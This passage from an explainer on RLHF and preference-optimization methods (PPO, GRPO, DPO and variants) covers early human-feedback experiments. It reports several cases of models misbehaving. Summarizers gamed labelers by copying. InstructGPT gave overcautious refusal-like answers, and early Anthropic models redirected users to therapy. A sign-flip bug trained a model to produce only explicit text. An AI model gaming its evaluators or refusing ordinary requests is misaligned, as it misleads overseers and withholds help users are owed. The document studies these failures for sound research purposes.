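R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The direction in which to move the parameters is then the average, over sampled responses, of

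R(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in parameters that raises the log-probability of that response fastest. The reward only multiplies this direction, so training never has to work out how the score would change if a word were slightly different.

REINFORCE's updates are right on average but noisy. Suppose three responses earn rewards of 10, 11 and 12. All the rewards are positive, so REINFORCE pushes up the probability of every response it samples, including the worst. It pushes the better ones up more, and since probabilities must add up to 1, the better ones become more likely over many batches, but any one batch may move the policy the wrong way. Subtracting a baseline of 11 changes the rewards to −1, 0 and 1, so REINFORCE now pushes the worst response down. The average direction of the updates stays the same as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the response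 being scored. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage.

A simple baseline is the running average of all rewards. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) recommends a better one, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others. If four responses earn 1, 2, 3 and 6, the baseline for the last is (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2, and its advantage is 6 − 2 = 4. The first has a baseline of 3.67 and an advantage of −2.67. RLOO adjusts for how hard the prompt is, unlike a running average across all prompts.

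### PPO: small steps and a value model

The early RLHF work on language used a more elaborate algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to reuse each batch of samples for several updates so that they could generate fewer samples. After the first update, though, the samples come from a slightly outdated policy, and repeated updates on them can change the policy far too much.

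PPO compares the current policy with the one that wrote the samples. For each token, let ρ be the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit, and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage. Training gains from raising the probability to 0.12, but gains nothing from raising it further on the same batch. With a negative advantage, the gain stops at 0.08. The minimum ensures that clipping never hides a mistake: if a good token's probability has fallen to 0.05, the full push to restore it remains.

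Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. RLHF still uses a KL penalty alongside clipping, because clipping limits how far each update moves the policy, while the penalty limits the policy's total distance from the reference model.

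PPO also needs a value model, or critic, which supplies its baseline. The value model takes the prompt and the response so far and predicts the remaining reward. If its prediction drops from 0.4 to 0.1 after one word halfway through a summary, that word probably made the summary worse, so it can receive a negative advantage even though the reward model scores only the finished summary. Stiennon and colleagues used a value model as large as the policy and started it from the reward model's parameters. They gave the value model and the policy separate parameters because, when the two shared them, early updates to the value function partly destroyed what the policy had learned in pre-training.

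Ahmadian and colleagues doubt that language models need PPO's precautions, which suit agents that start from random behaviour. A fine-tuned model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. In their experiments with Llama and Pythia models, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it did no harm. Relying more on the value model's predictions, and less on the reward each response received, steadily lowered the final reward. A plain policy-gradient method beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, depending on the dataset and model. These results are compatible with the robot results, since clipping matters most when updates would otherwise be large.

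### GRPO: comparison within a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipping but drops the value model. Researchers at DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). They pointed out that a value model takes a lot of memory and computation, and that it is hard to train accurately at every token when only the last token receives a score.

GRPO instead has the policy write a group of responses to each prompt, 64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. For the earlier rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a good sentence in a below-average response is penalized as much as the rest of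 it.

In this example, GRPO's advantages are RLOO's multiplied by a constant, but the constant differs between prompts because GRPO divides by the spread of each group's rewards. Rewards of 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 and 1.06 give the same advantages as 1, 2, 3 and 6, even though under the Bradley-Terry model, differences that small make either response almost equally likely to be preferred. If all the responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from that group except to stay near the reference model.

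PPO for language models usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token. GRPO instead adds it to the training loss as a separate term, which keeps it out of the advantages.

GRPO raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. Accuracy improved both for single answers and for majority votes over several attempts, but the chance that *at least one* of several attempts was right did not rise. This fits the formula for the best policy, which shifts probability among responses that the reference model can already produce. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using GRPO on a much larger general-purpose model, where omitting a critic as big as the policy saves correspondingly more.

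### What each method holds in memory

| Method | Models in training | Fixed models | Source of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Policy | Reference model, reward model | Running average of rewards |
| RLOO | Policy | Reference model, reward model | Other responses to the same prompt |
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reference model, reward model | Value model's prediction |
| GRPO | Policy | Reference model, reward model | Average of the group |

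PPO therefore needs four models, while RLOO and GRPO need three. Dropping the fourth model usually saves more than a quarter of the memory, because that model is trained and so also needs memory for its gradients and the optimizer's records of past updates. PPO and GRPO don't need another copy of the policy that wrote the samples, since a program can save the token probabilities during generation. RLOO and GRPO use less memory but have to generate several responses per prompt.

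The list can be even shorter when an automatic check, such as comparison with a known answer to a mathematics problem, replaces the reward model. Lambert notes that developers often drop the KL penalty too when they train models to reason, which removes the need for a reference model. They can probably do without the penalty because a correct answer is harder to fake than a high score from a reward model.

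By 2026, RLHF had become one part of longer training processes. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, went through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then more supervised fine-tuning, and then a mixed stage that included reward models for general preferences. Lambert describes a newer pattern in which developers train separate specialist models and then train one final model to learn from all of them. Kimi K3 had nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten.

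### Do people choose the response with more reward?

Everything above assumes that a choice between two responses shows which has the higher reward. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare the total reward within each clip. But suppose an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal, and the other shows two steps away from it. Both clips total −2, so the model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either, although nearly everyone would choose the first.

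Knox and colleagues proposed a different model in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). It assumes that people judge by regret, which is how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best the agent could have done. Walking towards the goal has a regret of 0. Walking away has a regret of 4, since the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. They found that regret described people's actual choices better than total reward did, but they had not yet tried it with deep learning, so the result may not hold for large language models. A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), points out that if people choose by regret, a network trained on the usual assumption that they choose by total reward learns how each action compares with the best alternative, and developers then mistake this for reward.

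Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to text in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They argue that a person who reads half of a solution judges it by imagining how it will continue and comparing it with what the writer could have done instead. Their method, RePO, therefore scores each step by how much more likely it is under the trained policy than under the reference model, and by how far the model that wrote the response departs from the best policy in later steps.

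The objection matters little when people compare complete responses to a single prompt. A response's regret is the best achievable reward minus its own reward. The best achievable reward is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the comparison and the Bradley-Terry formula stays the same. The reward and regret interpretations differ when people judge unfinished reasoning or one turn of a longer conversation, or when a method assigns credit to individual steps.

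A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with RePO won 55.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an AI judge, after a correction for length. The same model won 32.9% with DPO and 52.3% with KTO, which learns from separate good and bad labels. KTO did better than RePO on another benchmark, Arena-Hard. Kim and colleagues also trained a smaller model with DPO on extra pairs in which a correct solution beat the same solution with its ending cut off. This raised its accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 72.6% to 77.7%, while RePO scored about 80% with or without the extra pairs. RePO seems to teach models to prefer complete solutions without the extra examples that DPO needs. However, the preference data were synthetic and the mathematics labels came from checking answers, so these gains support the training method but not the claim about how people judge.

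## What did the first large experiments with human preferences find?

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind found that labelers usually preferred the output of models trained on human choices, sometimes even over the output of a model a hundred times larger. The first of these experiments also produced a model that satisfied its labelers but did not do what the researchers wanted.

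### Summaries that copied

Ziegler and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters on four tasks. The two style tasks, cheerful and vividly descriptive continuations, needed little data. After training on 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the trained model's cheerful continuations to the original model's for 88% of passages, and training on 20,000 comparisons did no better. The team also trained a model to score highly on a classifier that recognises positive Amazon reviews. Labelers preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77% of the time, so a few thousand human choices were a better guide to "cheerful" than a ready-made measure of positive sentiment.

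The other two tasks were to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. The table shows how often labelers preferred the summaries of a model trained on 60,000 human labels. Each figure comes from 1,024 texts, with three labelers voting on each.

| Compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate reference summaries | 97% | 80% |
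| The reference summaries, written by people | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The last row is odd because a model that beats human writers 96% of the time loses to a rule that copies the opening. The model was mostly copying too. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news, but it chose where to copy from. Across all Reddit posts, 28.3% of its summaries began with the post's first three words, but only 0.2% did when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "so". Ziegler and colleagues called such models "smart copiers".

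Copying is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from the imitation-trained model. They had told labelers to penalise false statements but had not mentioned copying. Accuracy alone doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people, though. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers mainly checked for copying because it is quick to spot. Consistent with this, a researcher and a labeler agreed on the best of four Reddit summaries only 38% of the time, compared with 61% for two researchers and 46% for two labelers. Chance agreement would be 25%. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the work, acknowledged that the labelers' preferences "did not always match our own".

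A coding error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model learned to write fluent text that labelers would rate poorly. The instructions had told them to rate sexually explicit text very low. While the researchers were asleep, the model quickly learned to write only that kind of text, however innocent the prompt.

### Closer supervision of labelers

Stiennon and colleagues used the training and monitoring described earlier to try to bring labelers' judgments closer to those of the researchers. They collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries and trained larger models, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The reference summaries were written by Reddit users for their own posts. To limit the effect of length, the team kept only posts whose reference summary had 24 to 48 tokens.

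Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times as large. The larger feedback model did even better, but it also wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. Correcting for length lowered the feedback models' preference rates by about five percentage points, leaving the larger one at about 65%. Length also explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over an imitation-trained model of the same size.

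Labelers also favored the larger feedback model in separate quality ratings. They gave its summaries the top overall score of 7 in 45% of cases, compared with 23% for the references and 20% for the imitation-trained model. The biggest improvement was in coverage, where extra length probably helped most.

The model also did well on news articles, although it had trained only on Reddit summaries. It scored close to a model of the same size trained on news summaries, while using about half as many tokens per summary. This suggests that it had learned something about summaries in general, beyond the habits of Reddit users.

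Stiennon and colleagues tested what the reward model had learned by altering summaries. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person did what the post described, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. But when labelers made small edits that both improved and shortened a summary, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Some of the extra length in the trained model's summaries may therefore have come from a bias in the reward model that labelers didn't fully share.

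These results also help in judging Ziegler's labelers. On news articles, Stiennon's labelers again preferred the first three sentences to the reference summaries, and this time the researchers checked and mostly agreed with them, because the references were not very good. On Reddit posts, however, copying did poorly with Stiennon's labelers, whereas Ziegler's had preferred the first three sentences to the reference 97% of the time. The likely reason is that Stiennon's labelers were better trained, although his team had also filtered its posts more carefully.

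The experiment lacked an important baseline, a model trained to imitate high-quality summaries written by labelers. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time, and the team couldn't afford a comparable set of such summaries. The imitation-trained models learned instead from whatever Reddit users had written. The results therefore show that training on paid comparisons works better than imitating free examples, but they leave open whether it would work better than imitating good examples that cost the same to collect.

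### InstructGPT and general instructions

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended training on human feedback from summaries to almost any written request. They hired about 40 contractors, selected partly for their ability to recognise harmful text. The contractors wrote example responses to about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning. For the reward model, they ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 preference pairs per prompt. Most prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and more than 96% were in English.

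Labelers preferred responses from the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those from GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Part of the improvement came from imitating the contractors' responses, but labelers preferred the full model to one trained only on those responses about 73% of the time. The last stage of training used less than 2% as much computation as pre-training GPT-3.

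InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, it added made-up content 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It still tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it listed several theories. It could also be too cautious. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it was too cautious because they had instructed labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims.

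Whether InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 depended on the prompt. When asked for respectful language, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs. Without that request it did no better, and when asked to be toxic it was much more toxic than GPT-3. One would expect this from a model that had become better at following instructions of any kind. InstructGPT showed no clear improvement on two tests of social bias.

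Training on preferences also made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. To reduce it, Ouyang and colleagues added ordinary pre-training text to the reinforcement learning stage:

maximise: (average reward − KL penalty) + γ × average of log π(z)

Here z is a passage of pre-training text, and a larger γ gives more weight to predicting such text well. Adding this term reduced the drops in performance on every affected test without making labelers like the responses less, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests. Raising β, the weight of the KL penalty, worked less well because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading scores.

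### How to read a win rate

A win rate measures how often a particular group of labelers, following particular instructions, preferred one model's response to another's on a particular set of prompts. It can change a lot with the choice of comparison model. InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 fell from 85% to 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples of how to follow instructions. Many of the prompts came from people using earlier versions of InstructGPT, which could have disadvantaged GPT-3, but the researchers got similar results with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

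A high win rate can reflect a small improvement. If every labeler finds one response very slightly better, that response wins 100% of the time. A win rate is also an average, so a model can win most comparisons and still occasionally give dangerous advice.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether InstructGPT had learned only the tastes of the people who trained it. They hired a second group of labelers who had produced none of the training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original labelers. The team also divided the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. The preferences carried over to new labelers, but those labelers came from the same vendors as the original ones, and neither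 group consisted of the customers who had written the prompts.

Win rates can easily mislead. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, crowdworkers preferred the model's responses to those of professional writers 56% of the time. Bai and colleagues warned against reading much into this result because the writers had also supplied the prompts, many of which were easy and few of which resembled requests with much practical value. In one example, the model explained the origin of the word "gaol" fluently but made small errors that most readers would need a reference book to find. Labelers may reward errors this subtle, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't help.

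### Helpfulness against harmlessness

When helpfulness conflicted with other aims, OpenAI's labelers put helpfulness first in the training data, so InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions. In the final evaluation, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, which let them measure the conflict between the two.

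They trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons at a time, varying the mix from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. A reward model trained on only one kind did far worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing about harmlessness would be right about half the time, so doing much worse means it had learned a rule that favors harmful responses. For example, a reward model that has learned to value full answers will tend to prefer instructions for robbing a bank to a refusal.

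Training on mixed data solved much of this problem, especially for large models, which were probably better at telling harmful requests from ordinary ones. Giving harmlessness ten times its usual weight in training cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest reward model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5% in the largest (52 billion).

Earlier in the project, many of the policies told users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy or professional help. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Refusing is easy to learn because "I can't answer that" is a safe reply to almost any dangerous request, while being helpful takes a different skill for each task.

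The way the researchers had collected the data made this worse. Workers provoking the model picked the *more* harmful reply and the conversation continued from there, so the data contained many examples of what to avoid but few excellent replies to harmful requests. The researchers had hoped for a model that acted like a "hostage negotiator", explaining what was wrong with the request and perhaps talking the user out of it. They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and they advised others to have workers choose the better reply. Anthropic's next approach, in *Constitutional AI* (2022), kept human labels for helpfulness but used AI feedback for harmlessness, which a later section covers.

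After training on human preferences, Anthropic's models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on most standard tests when they received no worked examples, while the smallest models got worse. The larger models therefore showed no alignment tax, unlike InstructGPT. The two teams mostly used different tests, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

### Sparrow's separate rules

"Harmful" is a broad word, and labelers may disagree on what it covers. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, divided it into specific rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answered questions and could quote evidence from Google searches. Sparrow had 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Labelers picked the best of several replies. In a separate task, they received a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and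 recorded whether they had succeeded.

The team trained one reward model on the preferences and another to estimate the probability that Sparrow had kept or broken a given rule. In reinforcement learning, the main part of the reward was

reward = preference score + average rule score

after rescaling both terms, since their ranges differ. When Sparrow instead chose among finished replies, the program multiplied the preference score, converted to a number between 0 and 1, by the *geometric* mean of the rule scores. This punishes a single clear violation more. Suppose a reply certainly keeps 22 rules and has only a 1% chance of keeping the last. The ordinary average is 0.96, but the geometric mean is 0.01^(1/23), or 0.82.

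Training Sparrow on preferences alone made people like its replies more but also made it break more rules. Adding the rule scores and training on conversations in which people or another model had tried to provoke it reduced the violations. Labelers who tried to make the final version break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. When Sparrow quoted evidence for a factual answer, labelers judged the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time.

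The rules also made the labels more consistent. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 when labelers judged whether a conversation broke any specific harm rule, and 0.37 when they judged whether it was harmful in general. A classifier given the separate rules was also better at detecting violations. Given one conversation with a violation and one without, it ranked them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a classifier trained only to predict whether a conversation broke any rule. The classifier given the separate rules still reached 81% with half the training data, which is useful because collecting such data exposes people to unpleasant text.

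No list of rules covers every harm, though. When Glaese and colleagues asked labelers to look for harm of any kind, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms that the rules missed. Sparrow also became little better at following some of the existing rules, including those on stereotypes and medical advice. To protect labelers' well-being, the team had collected less data for these rules.

Rules that apply to one conversation at a time can also miss patterns across many conversations. Reinforcement learning raised Sparrow's average bias score from 0.05 to 0.10 on questions that gave too little information to answer. On this scale, 0 means no lean towards stereotypes and 1 means always giving the stereotyped answer. Much of the increase seems to have come from Sparrow saying "I don't know" less often. This can happen without any single answer looking bad, so labelers reading one conversation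 would be unlikely to notice it.

### Two reward models and a safety limit

Meta's researchers also separated the two aims in *Llama 2* (2023), training one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. They gave each model some data of the other kind. For example, about 10% of the safety model's training data concerned helpfulness. This seems a sensible precaution, given Anthropic's experience with reward models trained on only one kind of data.

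Scoring helpfulness and harm separately doesn't settle how much helpfulness to give up for safety. A fixed weight between the two scores has to suit the whole of training, even as the policy changes. *Safe RLHF*, from researchers at Peking University, instead set a limit on harm and adjusted the weight during training until the policy met it.

The labelers first marked each response as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

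The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model, R. The harmlessness rankings and safety marks trained a cost model, C, which gives more harmful responses higher scores. The safety marks were necessary because rankings reveal only differences between scores, and a limit needs a fixed zero. For each response, the researchers added this term to the usual loss:

−log σ(s × C(x, y))

where s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. This pushes unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below. The training problem is then

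maximise: average of R(x, y)
subject to: average of C(x, y) + d ≤ 0

where a larger d demands a safer average. To solve it, the researchers used a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price on harm:

minimise over the policy, maximise over λ ≥ 0: −average of R(x, y) + λ × (average of C(x, y) + d)

At each point in training, the policy is in effect trained to maximise R − λC, where R is the reward and C is the cost. If its responses are too harmful on average, λ rises, and if they are within the limit, λ falls. Suppose a detailed answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, while a refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. The answer scores higher when λ = 0.5 (2.5 against 1.5), but the refusal scores higher when λ = 2 (3 against 1). *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes how the original method updates λ and the policy together, with the usual KL penalty.

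The team put Alpaca-7B, a small open model, through three rounds of this training. From the second round on, researchers attacked the model to find new dangerous prompts, because it had learned to handle most of the old ones. Human evaluators found the final model more helpful and less harmful, and it balanced the two aims better than a model trained with a fixed weight.

However, the limit applies only to the average cost. Four responses with costs of −3, −3, −3 and 5 average −1, which satisfies the limit when d is 0 even though the last response is clearly harmful. The researchers would have preferred to require that every response be safe, but found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists two later methods that replace this limit. HC-RLHF requires the policy to meet a safety standard with high confidence,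 and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

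## Can a model learn from preferences without a reward model?

Yes, developers can fine-tune a model on the responses people approved, train it on responses with people's judgements included in the input, or use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs. These methods replace reinforcement learning with ordinary supervised training, usually on a fixed set of responses, so they take less compute and are easier to run. However, the simplest ones discard much of the feedback, and DPO has other drawbacks.

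### Imitating approved responses

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on only the responses people liked, with the same loss as for expert examples. *Bridging the Gap* cites a chatbot from 2017 and a translation system from 2018 that learned this way. OpenAI later trained text-davinci-002 on human demonstrations and on model outputs that received the highest possible rating.

One way to learn from preferences without a reward model is to train the model to imitate only the responses that people approved and discard the rest. Suppose a model gives two kinds of answer equally often, and people approve the better kind 80% of the time and the worse kind 40% of the time. Of 100 answers, 40 of the better kind and 20 of the worse kind remain. A model that imitates these perfectly gives the better kind two-thirds of the time, up from half. But a third of its training examples are still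 of the worse kind, and none of them shows what people rejected.

Developers can fine-tune a model on the chosen response from each preference pair and drop the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, tried this on Reddit summaries and found no significant improvement over the fine-tuned model they had started with. A chosen response may be only the better of two mediocre ones, so imitating it might not help.

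Developers can improve on simple imitation with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the model writes, say, ten responses to each prompt, a judge picks the best, and the model trains on that one. They can then repeat the process with the improved model. This method avoids reinforcement learning, but the judge is usually a reward model, as it was for Meta's Llama 2. The method also discards the other nine responses and any record of how much better the best one was. If all ten are bad, the model trains on the least bad one unless developers set a minimum score.

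### Writing to a label

Another approach keeps the rejected responses and tells the model which they are. During training, developers put a marker for "good" or "bad" before each response and minimise

loss = −log π(y | f, x)

where f is the marker. When the model is in use, they always supply the marker for "good". The model has then learned from both kinds of response, though part of its training has gone into writing bad responses that nobody will ask for.

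The label still leaves out how good a response was and what it was compared with. The judgement can also come from a model. *Bridging the Gap* describes a 2023 experiment that applied the idea during pre-training, using toxicity scores from a model trained on rankings. This produced less toxic text than ordinary pre-training did.

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared this labelling method with DPO and other methods on models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge. DPO did as well or better at every size, though the difference was significant only from 13 billion parameters up. The larger DPO models also matched the responses that supervised fine-tuning would have used as targets, which the labelling method didn't do at any size.

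### How DPO works

RLHF goes from a reward to the policy that is best under it. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the best policy also works in the other direction. Given a policy, it yields the reward for which that policy would be best. The derivation starts from the formula in the section on RLHF:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Take logarithms of both sides:

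log π\*(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

Solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

This looks useless at first, because nobody can compute Z(x). But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Substitute the formula for both the chosen response w and the rejected response l:

r_w − r_l = β log(π\*(w)/π_ref(w)) + β log Z(x) − β log(π\*(l)/π_ref(l)) − β log Z(x)

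Both responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) is the same number in both places and cancels. Write Δ for what remains, apart from β:

Δ = log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l))

The probability that a labeler prefers w is then σ(βΔ). DPO puts the policy in training where π\* stood and minimises

loss = −log σ(βΔ)

This is the usual loss for a reward model, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that this form can represent any preferences that the Bradley-Terry model allows. Any reward function can be put in this form by adding a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect comparisons between responses to that prompt.

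Take one preference pair, with β = 0.1 and these log-probabilities for the whole responses:

| | Reference model | Policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −42 | −40 | +2 |
| Rejected response | −45 | −48 | −3 |

Here Δ = 2 − (−3) = 5, so βΔ = 0.5. The implied preference is σ(0.5), or 62%, and the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.47. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the implied preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69.

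The update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, each with a weight of β × (1 − 0.62) = 0.038. If the update raises Δ to 6, the implied preference rises to 65% and the loss falls to 0.44. A pair with Δ = −5 would have a weight of 0.062, so training gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

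Compared with the reference model, the policy in this example has multiplied the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by e⁵, or about 148, but the implied probability that the chosen response is preferred is only 62%. When β is small, even a modest preference requires a large shift in the policy's probabilities.

During training, DPO holds two models in memory, the policy and a fixed reference model, and generates no text. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the PPO training that Rafailov and colleagues ran. A later section examines this comparison. DPO works best when the reference model resembles the model that wrote the responses. If that original model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses.

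### What the main variants change

Researchers have since proposed many other losses. The table shows three of the best known alongside DPO, where h is log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for one response, z is an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and a is the average log-probability per token.

| Method | Feedback needed | Loss for one example |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference pair | −log σ(βΔ) |
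| IPO | Preference pair | (Δ − 1/(2β))² |
| KTO | One approved or rejected response | Approved: 1 − σ(β(h − z)); rejected: 1 − σ(β(z − h)) |
| SimPO | Preference pair | −log σ(β(a_w − a_l) − γ) |

**Identity preference optimization (IPO)** addresses a problem that arises when preferences look certain. Most datasets hold one judgement per pair, so the chosen response has won 100% of its comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, only an infinite difference in reward makes a win certain. The DPO loss therefore keeps falling as Δ grows, whatever the value of β, and the pull towards the reference model weakens. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Azar and colleagues, who devised IPO, pointed out that a separately trained reward model guards against this, and that without one the policy may end up always giving the same response.

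In IPO, the policy's reward is the chance that a response beats one drawn from the reference model (*Explicit Preference Optimization*, 2025). This chance lies between 0 and 1, so it can't grow large enough to overwhelm the KL penalty, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit (*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, 2025). IPO gives Δ a target, which is 1/(2 × 0.1) = 5 when β = 0.1. This is exactly the gap in the worked example, so IPO would leave it unchanged, and would narrow it if it grew further, while DPO would keep widening it.

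*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small artificial test in which DPO overfitted and IPO didn't. But IPO's fixed target can be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO can reach zero loss on a pair and still rank it wrongly. Suppose the reference model's log-probability is 8 higher for the rejected response than for the chosen one. If IPO's target is to shift that difference by 5, the rejected response is still 3 higher after training, and the policy is about 20 times as likely to write it as the chosen one.

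**Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO)** needs no pairs, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Ethayarajh and colleagues had found that a simplified PPO, with a reward of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one, matched DPO on all but their largest model. That suggested plain labels might be enough. They based KTO on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO estimates its reference point, z, with little computation by pairing each prompt in a batch with the response to another prompt and averaging the log-ratios. A policy that raises the probability of text indiscriminately also raises z, so it makes no progress. KTO's default settings weigh gains and losses equally, although prospect theory is best known for the claim that losses weigh more than equal gains.

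Replacing DPO with KTO on the same data raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 40.0% to 53.5%. With only one response from each pair, KTO still reached 50.0%. In another test, KTO outperformed DPO even after the researchers discarded 90% of the approved responses and gave the rest more weight. KTO also learns little from examples that are extremely hard for the policy. This helps when those examples are mislabeled, but Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the model may also fail to learn from hard examples that are labeled correctly.

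**Simple preference optimization (SimPO)** drops the reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, observed that DPO rewards a response for becoming more probable than it was under the reference model, but the policy generates text using only its own probabilities. After DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. SimPO therefore uses the average log-probability per token as the reward. A total would penalize long responses, because every token lowers it. A 20-token response with a total of −20 averages −1.0 per token, while a 100-token response with a total of −80 averages −0.8 and so gets the higher reward. SimPO also requires the chosen response's reward to exceed the rejected one's by a margin, γ. It has no KL penalty and relies on small updates and varied data to keep the policy from drifting.

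Meng and colleagues compared these methods on two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The figures are percentage win rates against versions of GPT-4, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for response length.

| | Base model, AlpacaEval 2 | Base model, Arena-Hard | Instruct model, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct model, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 1.3 | 17.1 | 12.6 |
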